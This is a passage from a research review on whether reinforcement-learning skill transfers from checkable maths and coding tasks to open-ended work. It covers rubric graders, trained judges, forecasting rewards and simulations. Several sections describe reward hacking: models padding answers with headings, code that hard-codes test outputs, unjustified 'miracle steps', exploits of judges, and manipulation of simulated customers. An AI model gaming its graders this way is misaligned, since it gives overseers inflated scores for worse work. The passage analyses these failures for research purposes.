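The studies above all measure transfer between tasks with reference answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation. Earlier comparisons of RLVR with RLHF changed the training questions and the reward source at once, so nobody could tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately.

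They trained copies of a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights, each on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with reference answers, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. For chat requests, the reward came from a reward model that never saw a reference answer. For the other prompts, it came from either a verifier or the reward model.

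The table shows results for competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two tests of conversation (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard). In the conversation tests, another language model compares the trained model's replies with those of a version of GPT-4, and the score is the trained model's win rate.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
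| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Skill transferred much better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Training on chat produced 93% of the MATH500 gain from training on mathematics with a verifier, but the mathematics training produced only 45% of the AlpacaEval gain from training on chat.

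The prompts and the reward both contributed to this difference. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts added another 26.9. With web questions, changing only the reward added 12.7 points. A reward model seems to help most when good answers can differ in more than their final result, because it then has more to compare.

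More training on checkable questions didn't close the gap. The copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through its prompts and 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat copy's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2. General-Reasoner-4B, another team's model of the same size, scored 30.3 after training on 46 times as many checkable questions.

Only part of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 reflects conversational skill gained from mathematics, because the base model often failed to stop writing. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Llama model that already followed instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

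The strong transfer from chat to mathematics may depend partly on the reward model. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, so the chat-trained model had little direct practice. But Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned from human preferences to recognize correct answers and sound reasoning. If so, some of the mathematical improvement came from this ability, and a weaker reward model might not produce it. Two smaller reward models gave similar mathematics scores, though both were trained on the same preference data.

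The same pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion weights, which is still tiny by frontier standards. The models gave single replies without extended reasoning. Using a language model as the judge also adds uncertainty. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the mathematics copy and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the chat copy. The chat copy still scored higher, but a judge and a reward model may share preferences that people don't. The study also measures only conversation, where a reader can judge a reply at once, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training helps a model make a plan that works a year later.

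### Why the results differ

The studies agree that skill often transfers between mathematics and code, and that it transfers less well to less similar work. They disagree about whether training on mathematics makes a model better or worse at other subjects overall, probably largely because they started from different models. Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned to write long solutions, so it had fewer general habits left to gain. Huan's and Yin's teams started from base models, which can improve on many tests just by learning to answer in the expected form.

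Much of a model's gain from training can come from learning the expected answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a base model scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't put its answers where the grading program looked for them. Formatting doesn't explain every gain, though. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of their base model's MATH-500 answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training.

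### Longer tasks and games

Short questions don't test most of what an agent does over several hours. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers mostly test trained agents on tasks like those used in training. In two recent experiments, Surge AI, which also built the training tasks, tested agents on tasks less like the ones they were trained on.

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, which involved spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of runs in which it formally tested its work rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the researchers didn't explicitly reward testing. But the model was first trained to imitate a stronger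 one, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights on 1,700 coding tasks, using only reinforcement learning. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tested. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent builds a complete software system, it finished 5 of 20 projects, up from 1. Experts estimated that some of these projects would take a person up to 400 hours, and no training task was that long. The four extra successes could be partly luck, but the overall improvement across the benchmarks is very unlikely to be luck.

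The untrained model often came close to solving the tasks it failed. On DeepSWE, where the task is to add features to existing software, its typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model would overlook a requirement or check only the cases its code already handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. This is good evidence that persistence and checking transfer to much longer jobs, but all six benchmarks are coding or technical tasks that a program grades.

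Games are closer to strategy, and *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combined them with mathematics training. Mathematics produced most of the improvement on seven tests of general reasoning, and the games added a little more. The best version, which also rewarded good intermediate steps, did better than the other trained versions at simulated household tasks and online shopping. The training environment may matter too, since *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better to unfamiliar environments after training in ones that provide rich information and require complex planning. None of these experiments let agents choose their own goals, so they don't test whether agents get better at doing so.

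### What might carry over

Some of the transfer probably comes from shared reasoning habits, such as dividing a problem into parts and keeping track of its conditions. Programmers, mathematicians and people planning research projects all need these habits. But someone planning a research project also has to decide which conditions matter, whereas in a mathematics problem they are given.

Longer deliberation is another possible explanation, but at most a partial one. R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer as it improved. But in Yin and colleagues' experiment, the trained models became more accurate on MATH500 while their answers stayed about as long as the base model's. Cheng and colleagues found that training on code, logic or tables made answers shorter.

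The clearest evidence for error checking is the rise in testing on long tasks. Its value for open-ended work is less certain, because feedback there is less definite than the test result a coding agent can get within seconds. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had their papers reviewed many times but didn't start over when the reviews were bad. A model can carry the habit of checking over to open-ended work without learning how to respond to ambiguous criticism.

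Forgetting reduces transfer, but reinforcement learning seems to limit forgetting by making only small changes to the model. Huan and colleagues asked their models for a resignation email and counted the tokens whose ranking differed from the base model's. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation, including words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical solution. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that transfer depends on whether a model learns from its own attempts. Supervised training on those attempts also transfers well.

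Even so, reinforcement learning can weaken other skills. When Yin and colleagues further trained their chat-trained model on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Cheng and colleagues found that training on only harder mathematics problems raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval's easy programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%. A lab that trains a model on the hardest checkable problems may therefore have to keep training it on other skills to preserve them.

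### A guess at the exchange rate

If transfer is weak but dependable, a lab could make up for it with more training. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau imagines using olympiad problems to make a model better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He guesses that this would take "modally somewhere 3-10x" as many examples as training on the comparisons themselves, but notes that the factor wouldn't be constant, because returns diminish.

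Even if a lab needed ten times as many checkable problems as expert judgements, the problems might still be affordable. Producing 100,000 olympiad-style problems with answers could well cost less than collecting 10,000 careful judgements from mathematicians.

The experiments suggest that the factor varies widely. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 3,000 science questions improved mathematics almost as much as 3,000 mathematics problems did, so the factor was close to 1. In conversation, by contrast, a model that Yin and colleagues trained on about 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, while General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3 after training on 230,000 checkable questions. The two models had different training recipes, and conversation may be less closely related to those questions than judging proofs is to solving olympiad problems. The factor is also useful only while more practice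 keeps helping, and the mathematics-trained model's conversation scores had almost stopped rising.

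## Can open-ended work be given an automatic grader?

Wei's verifier's law implies that to train a model on open-ended work, a lab has to make the work easier to check. Researchers have tried to score such work using written criteria, language models that act as judges, small or unreliable answer keys, events that later settle a question, and simulated worlds. All of these can supply the score that an algorithm like GRPO needs. The hard part is keeping that score an accurate measure of quality over a long training run, because training reinforces whatever raises it.

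### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to one request and gives each criterion a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such lists could take reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. A language model, the rubric grader, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is then

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

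where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader accepts that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the request is for a six-month plan to find out why a new battery loses capacity. The table scores two hypothetical drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two rival explanations | 5 | Met | Met |
| Includes an experiment that would tell them apart | 8 | Met: open aged cells and look for cracked electrodes | Accepted: promises "a decisive experiment" |
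| Says when to abandon the approach | 4 | Not met | Accepted: "we will stop if results disappoint" |
| Is clearly organized | 3 | Not met | Met: has headings |
| Reward | 20 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Draft A is the better plan because somebody could carry it out, but Draft B gets the higher reward because the grader scores promises as if they were content.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the training score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to cheat. Suppose a grader scores a draft full of vague promises above one that proposes real experiments. If both drafts come up in the same GRPO group, the vague one gets a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so the update makes vague promises more likely and real experiments less likely. Similarly, a criterion like "is clearly organized" appears in many rubrics,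 so a model that starts every answer with tidy headings earns those points on all of them.

Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is often to write a better answer, so score and quality rise together. Once the model has made the easy improvements, exploiting the grader's biases can become easier than improving the answer further.

The table shows a grader giving credit for things that aren't there. A rubric can also leave something out, such as whether the laboratory can afford the plan. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A better grader fixes only part of the problem, since they found that even strong graders applying a rubric can favor answers that judges without the rubric rate worse overall.

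Models can hack verifiers too. A program that returns 0, 1 and 55 would pass Lambert's three Fibonacci tests without calculating anything. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues describe "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the correct answer with no valid derivation. They link these jumps to memorized answers and propose grading the reasoning with a rubric. A programmer can block the Fibonacci trick by adding a few hidden tests, but nobody has an equally simple way to stop models from gaming a grader of research plans.

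### When the score and the quality come apart

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the training-data company Scale AI, measured the extent of this over a long training run. They trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The researchers treated the score from Claude, which costs about 20 times as much to run, as the best available estimate of quality.

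On hard medical questions, the scores from Claude and the training judge both rose at first. The score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

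Claude's score fell while the other judge's rose. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain that, because it would have kept the two scores the same distance apart. Claude can misjudge medical answers, and its errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the padding in the answers makes it more likely that they really got worse.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All 16 attempts at a request are graded with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. When a step omits "is clearly organized", headings earn no points. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's science score ended near 53%, compared with 46% when all the criteria were used, but it still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

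Dropout slows the decline without stopping it, probably because it makes the reward for headings less reliable but no smaller on average. If every criterion has the same chance of staying in, their average contributions all shrink by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Dropout is even less effective when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward good organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a block.

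Dropout also barely changed the highest medical score reached during training, which was 31.5% with half the criteria omitted. A developer could have done about as well by stopping the ordinary run at step 240, but would have needed the expensive judge to know when to stop.

Rubrics are also weak at ranking the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* traces much of the trouble to rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from great ones, and reduces it by deriving criteria from comparisons among strong, varied answers. A person or model still has to recognize what makes an answer excellent. For a business plan, that may become clear only after the company has tried it.

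### Training the judge

The grader itself can improve with training. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe a method from Meta with two stages:

1. The model that will later be trained, called the policy, answers a set of problems. A strong language model labels each answer correct or incorrect. A judge then learns by reinforcement learning to reason about an answer and predict its label, earning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
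2. The policy trains on new problems, with the judge's scores as its reward.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and the judge had 32 billion. The judge learned only from answers the policy gave before the policy's training began. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The judge didn't see a reference answer in these runs.

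| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1 |
| The policy itself as an untrained judge | 38.8 |
| The policy-sized judge after training | 37.8 |
| Untrained 32-billion-weight judge | 41.9 |
| The same judge, trained on another model's answers | 40.4 to 41.1 |
| The same judge, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

The best result also beat the 39.6 that the policy reached with an ordinary verifier on easier-to-check problems. Differences of one or two points could be noise, but the eight-point gain over the starting model is unlikely to be. The judge's size seems to matter more than its training. This is a problem for frontier labs, which don't have a much larger model to judge their best one.

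For open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues used only an untrained judge, the same size as the policy, which compared answers in pairs. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.2% to 49.2%, but another language model decided the wins, so the caution about Yin and colleagues' scores applies here too. The evidence that training a judge helps comes from mathematics, where labels are available, and strategy has no comparable supply of them.

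*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that untrained judges are easy to exploit even on school-level word problems. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, with no strange phrases or obvious tricks that a person skimming the answers might notice.

### Learning from few or unreliable labels

Experts could label only a few strategic decisions, and their labels would often be wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much label scarcity and error RLVR can tolerate. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision.

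Training on only eight problems raised a math-specialized Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by about 30 points and a Llama model's by about 11. To test unreliable labels, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

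Rewards without any outside check did much worse. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models. Another Qwen model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximized agreement. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answers led to collapse in every case.

Learning carried over to new problems when the training reward rose slowly. The Llama model came close to its maximum reward within 55 steps on the eight mathematics problems, while the specialized Qwen model took 302. Llama's answers were more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain why its learning failed to carry over. Its written reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which suggests it was memorizing them.

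To test this explanation, the team trained a Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then had it imitate worked solutions. The model could then learn under all three kinds of weak supervision. It couldn't when the same extra text was followed by training on final solutions alone. This experiment is better evidence than Qwen's MATH-500 scores, which may have been inflated by memorized problems.

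Tolerance for 70% wrong labels seems to conflict with another result from Aggarwal and colleagues. They trained a model on problems with complicated answers, using a small verifier that agreed with human labels on 83% of a difficult test set, and the model's average score fell from 13.3 to 9.5. With a larger verifier that agreed 95% of the time, the score rose to 31.8. A plausible explanation is that a wrong label affects one question, whereas a verifier may repeat the same mistake on thousands, so a model can learn one trick that works on all of them. If so, a few hundred fallible expert verdicts could be safer to train on than an automatic grader that is more accurate on average.

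For strategy, the equivalent of Rahman and colleagues' preparation would be a large body of text in which people reason soundly towards decisions, including the options they rejected, but such text is scarce. Rahman and colleagues also used only tests with checkable answers, so their conditions are at best a reasonable guess for open-ended work.

### Forecasts that resolve

Nobody can grade a prediction about next month's election today, but next month a program can. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-weight model on such questions. The model states a probability p that an event will happen. Once the outcome y is known (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), the reward is

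R = −(p − y)²

This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening.

| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The accurate forecast earns the most reward on average. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the average reward is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the average reward is highest when p = q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. When the training reward is strictly proper, the agent that maximizes it is also the best forecaster. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the argument to agents that update their forecasts over several dates.

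*Future-as-Label* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes more. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier reward is −0.98 and the logarithmic reward is −4.6.

A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If an event with a 70% chance happens, an overconfident forecast of 90% scores higher than the accurate one, and training reinforces it. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, can be measured only over many events. The method therefore needs many questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates about 50,000 from news articles. Some have free-form answers, for which the Brier score gives little reward for a correct guess made with low confidence. Adding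 a reward for accuracy made the model more willing to guess on hard questions.

Training language models to forecast events has produced moderate gains. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the early improvement in Brier scores at 5–10%. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Repeating questions could cause this, since a model that has memorized an outcome scores best by forecasting one of those extremes. Xu et al. add that a model may have read about an event during pretraining. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, and its agents improved over eight days of training.

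Being good at forecasting isn't the same as being good at strategy. Forecasts about the news can be graded because the questions resolve whatever the model predicts. But a laboratory head choosing between two machines wants to know what would happen if she bought either one. She will buy only one, so the forecast about the other can't be checked.

### Simulated worlds and self-play

In a simulation, a model can run the same company or laboratory thousands of times from the same starting point and try different choices. Years of simulated time may take minutes, and a program can calculate the reward from the final profit or the number of discoveries.

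Self-play also supplies an opponent, which is a copy of the model. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Because the two are equally strong, each wins about half the time, so a group of eight games has a 99% chance of containing both wins and losses. The opponent improves along with the model, which gives strategy a sequence of increasingly difficult exercises like the one mathematics already has.

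The check is perfect only inside the simulation. Suppose simulated customers respond to price and ignore how often a product breaks. A model trained to maximize profit would learn to make the product as cheaply as possible, and a real company that followed its advice would lose its customers. This is reward hacking, with the simulated world as the flawed grader. Language models could play the customers more realistically, but the model being trained might then discover phrases that make a simulated customer agree to anything. Playing against copies of the model has a similar limit, since real rivals may bluff or cooperate in ways the copies never do.

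Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, wrote in October 2026 that the hard part of extending reinforcement learning is making realistic, correct training environments in large numbers. For software, the training environment can be nearly the same as the real one, because an agent can practise on the programs people use. Nobody can copy a market or a scientific field this way. A designer could check a simulated market by testing whether it ranks past business strategies in the order of their actual results, though there are few clean historical comparisons.

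The evidence that such practice carries over is limited. In the experiment that combined games with mathematics training, adding the games improved general reasoning only slightly.

### Is feedback on strategy too slow and too rare?

A skeptic can argue that none of this applies to research taste, because the feedback that matters takes years and comes only a few times in a career. Suppose good taste raises a major project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. The standard error of the success rate after n projects is about 0.5/√n, so that difference reaches two standard errors after about 400 projects, which would take 800 years for a researcher who starts one every two years.

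One approach is to use a faster proxy for success. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other, and trained a judge model to pick the more-cited paper using the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the trained model reached 83.1% on papers published after the training period. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so large models may already have much of this judgement.

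The judge was then used to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model produced a group of ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 0.71. The trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report a similar gain in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, which compares new ideas with historical ones that had the same research goal.

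These results show that the delay is less of an obstacle than it seems, because decades of past choices already have outcomes. But both teams judged ideas by their estimated impact, without waiting to see whether they worked. Citations also favor fashionable topics, so a model rewarded for predicted citations might learn to propose whatever the field already likes. And abandoned projects usually leave no paper to learn from.

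Another reply is to grade many small choices instead of one large one. A research project contains dozens of questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether an effect will survive a larger dataset, and thousands of projects could supply enough outcomes to train on. Sherburn's TasteVal already scores choices of this size. But quick results don't always show whether the larger choice was right. A problem can look unpromising at every check for ten years and still have been the right one to work on, and a model trained on quick results would learn to drop it.

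A model may judge plans better than it produces them, in which case its own judgement could train it. Aggarwal and colleagues' smallest model improved this way, from 35.2 to 38.8, but training the judge further didn't help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training on self-made rewards mostly ended in collapse. Training a model on its own judgement can probably bring out taste it already has, but adds little new taste.

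The objection is therefore strongest for choices that go against a field's current opinion and take decades to be proven right. It is much weaker for the everyday decisions within a project, which are more common and can be judged sooner.

### What each route could reach

The table matches the five routes to the parts of the laboratory head's job. The matches are judgements about what training could plausibly improve, because most of the experiments tested something narrower.

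| Route | Parts of strategic skill within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric graders | Planning, where experts know how to criticize a plan | The model can learn the form of a good plan without the content |
| Trained judges | Choosing a problem, where citations or expert verdicts exist | The judge probably has to be stronger than the model it trains |
| Weak supervision | Any part where the model already reasons soundly | The successes so far are on checkable tasks |
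| Resolved forecasts | Planning under uncertainty, and recognizing that a project is failing | Only the plan that somebody carries out gets an outcome |
| Simulations and self-play | Dealing with other agents, learning from experience, changing course | The simulation may not resemble the world |

Kirgis and colleagues' research agents failed most clearly at changing course, but this may be easier to train than choosing a problem. A developer could build simulated projects, make the obvious first approach a dead end in half of them, and reward only the final result. An agent that never started over would fail half the projects, and one that gave up at the first setback would abandon many approaches that would have worked. The developer would have to make the dead ends hard to recognize, though, or the agent would learn to spot patterns in how the projects were built instead of learning to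 tell when an approach is failing.

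## Will the gap persist, widen or close?

Simulated projects with built-in dead ends might teach a model when to change course, but the model would also keep improving at mathematics and coding in the meantime. The gap would close only if open-ended skill grew faster than checkable skill, and it would widen if open-ended skill grew more slowly.

### Choosing a scale

Comparing how fast checkable and open-ended skills are growing requires a common scale, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Suppose a model can complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and open-ended tasks that take 15 minutes, and a year later the limits are 16 hours for checkable tasks and 2 hours for open-ended ones. The gap has widened from 3.75 hours to 14 if measured as a difference, but narrowed from 16-fold to 8-fold if measured as a ratio.

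| Scale | Gap at the start | Gap a year later | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 | 16 − 2 = 14 | Widening |
| Doublings | 4 (from 15 minutes to 4 hours) | 3 (from 2 hours to 16) | Closing |

A manager deciding how much work to hand over may care about the gap in hours, while a forecaster who expects task lengths to keep doubling will prefer to measure it in doublings. If a scale stops at the level of the best human, a model that reaches the top on checkable tasks can't score any higher there, so any progress on open-ended work makes the gap appear to close.

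The same thing happens with real results. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The shortfall in dollars fell by about 15%, while the ratio of the human's balance to the model's fell from about 60 to 6. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, considers the direction of the gap one of the most important open questions in AI forecasting and knows of no evaluation that can settle it.

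### One curve or two?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that month that unverifiable tasks follow a different curve and level off at a lower point.

The open-ended tasks in Anthropic's data are coding requests without a clear specification. Claude's success rate on them reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. The request was vague, but it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed. The success rates also rely on a Claude model's judgment of the sessions. They are decent evidence that models can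 now handle vague instructions, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check.

Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to testing judgement. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The rise is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

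Anthropic also gives every new model the same checkable task of making a training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. This increase can't be directly compared with the rise from 51% to 64%, because one measures a speed multiple and the other a share of comparisons. The figures therefore can't show whether the two skills follow the same curve.

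Ord's claim is also hard to test this early. The table shows two hypothetical skills that follow S-shaped (logistic) curves. Both start at 1 and roughly double each period at first, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 25.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 18.2 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 22.9 |

After two periods the curves differ by less than a tenth, too little to detect in noisy measurements, but after eight, one skill is three times the other. Anthropic's observation that the curve hasn't bent is therefore weak evidence against a lower plateau, and confirming the plateau would take a longer record than anyone has. The two sides are also closer than they seem, because Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from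 a competent one, though it thinks a general stall is unlikely.

### Why it might widen

The main reason to expect checkable and open-ended skill to improve at different rates is that skill learned by reinforcement may stay narrow. On this view, pretraining gives a model broad ability, and RLVR raises that ability much further, but only on the tasks the model practises. Open-ended skill then grows no faster than pretraining improves, and pretraining is constrained by the limited supply of human-written text. The transfer experiments support a milder version of this view, because skill did carry over to other tasks, but less well to less similar ones.

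Commercial priorities push in the same direction. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the AI industry set out to build general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research, which both help a company build its next model.

Progress on checkable tasks may also be speeding up. METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building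 AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the central estimate is right, open-ended skill would also have to grow nearly twice as fast as before to keep the gap from widening. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of growth in open-ended skill.

### Why it might persist

The gap could stay roughly constant if transfer provides part of the improvement in open-ended work and targeted training provides the rest. Let ΔC be the yearly rise in checkable skill, τ the fraction of it that carries over, and D the improvement from training aimed directly at open-ended weaknesses. The yearly change in the gap is then

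(1 − τ)ΔC − D

If checkable skill rises by 10 points a year and 40% of that gain transfers to open-ended skill, training targeted at open-ended skill has to add another 6 points a year to hold the gap steady. If checkable skill instead rises by 19 points a year, that training has to add 11.4.

Users complain about a weakness, a lab builds training tasks for it, the next model improves, and users start complaining about something else. This pattern fits Karpathy's amended view that models are good at what is verifiable and what labs care about. Models' recent progress at Earthborne Rangers shows how fast a weakness can shrink, although it isn't clear what caused the improvement.

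The two terms need not balance, though. If the gap is the same size after a decade, it will probably have widened in some years and narrowed in others, depending on what the labs worked on.

### Why it might close

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The precedent is encouraging, but a choice of research problem may take years to judge, while a reader can judge the explanation of a joke in seconds.

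Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a different reason in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He observes that many of the tasks AI researchers do would take a person only a few hours. If a long project consists mostly of such tasks, a model that gets better at them also gets better at the project. Someone still has to decide which tasks to do, and Clark's argument is strongest if that decision is a small part of the job.

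The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to remove the shortage of training tasks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research is verifiable in the same way as competitive programming and well-defined mathematics. Once models can do engineers' work, he expects them to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist now.

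Adding more environments could close the gap if open-ended skill lags because labs have too few of them. It would help much less if the problem is poor scoring, because adding more simulated companies doesn't make any of them more realistic. Labs would then also need better graders.

### Trends on messier work

The evidence from messier work is mixed. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. According to Wiblin, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI graders had replaced the human ones by then, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but less than a year earlier, AI graders had also preferred the human work.

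Models do much worse when they have to run a business. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. The agents hired staff and dealt with suppliers, but the one running the shop did almost no long-term strategic planning. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't prove much. Wiblin's overall impression is that models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy tasks.

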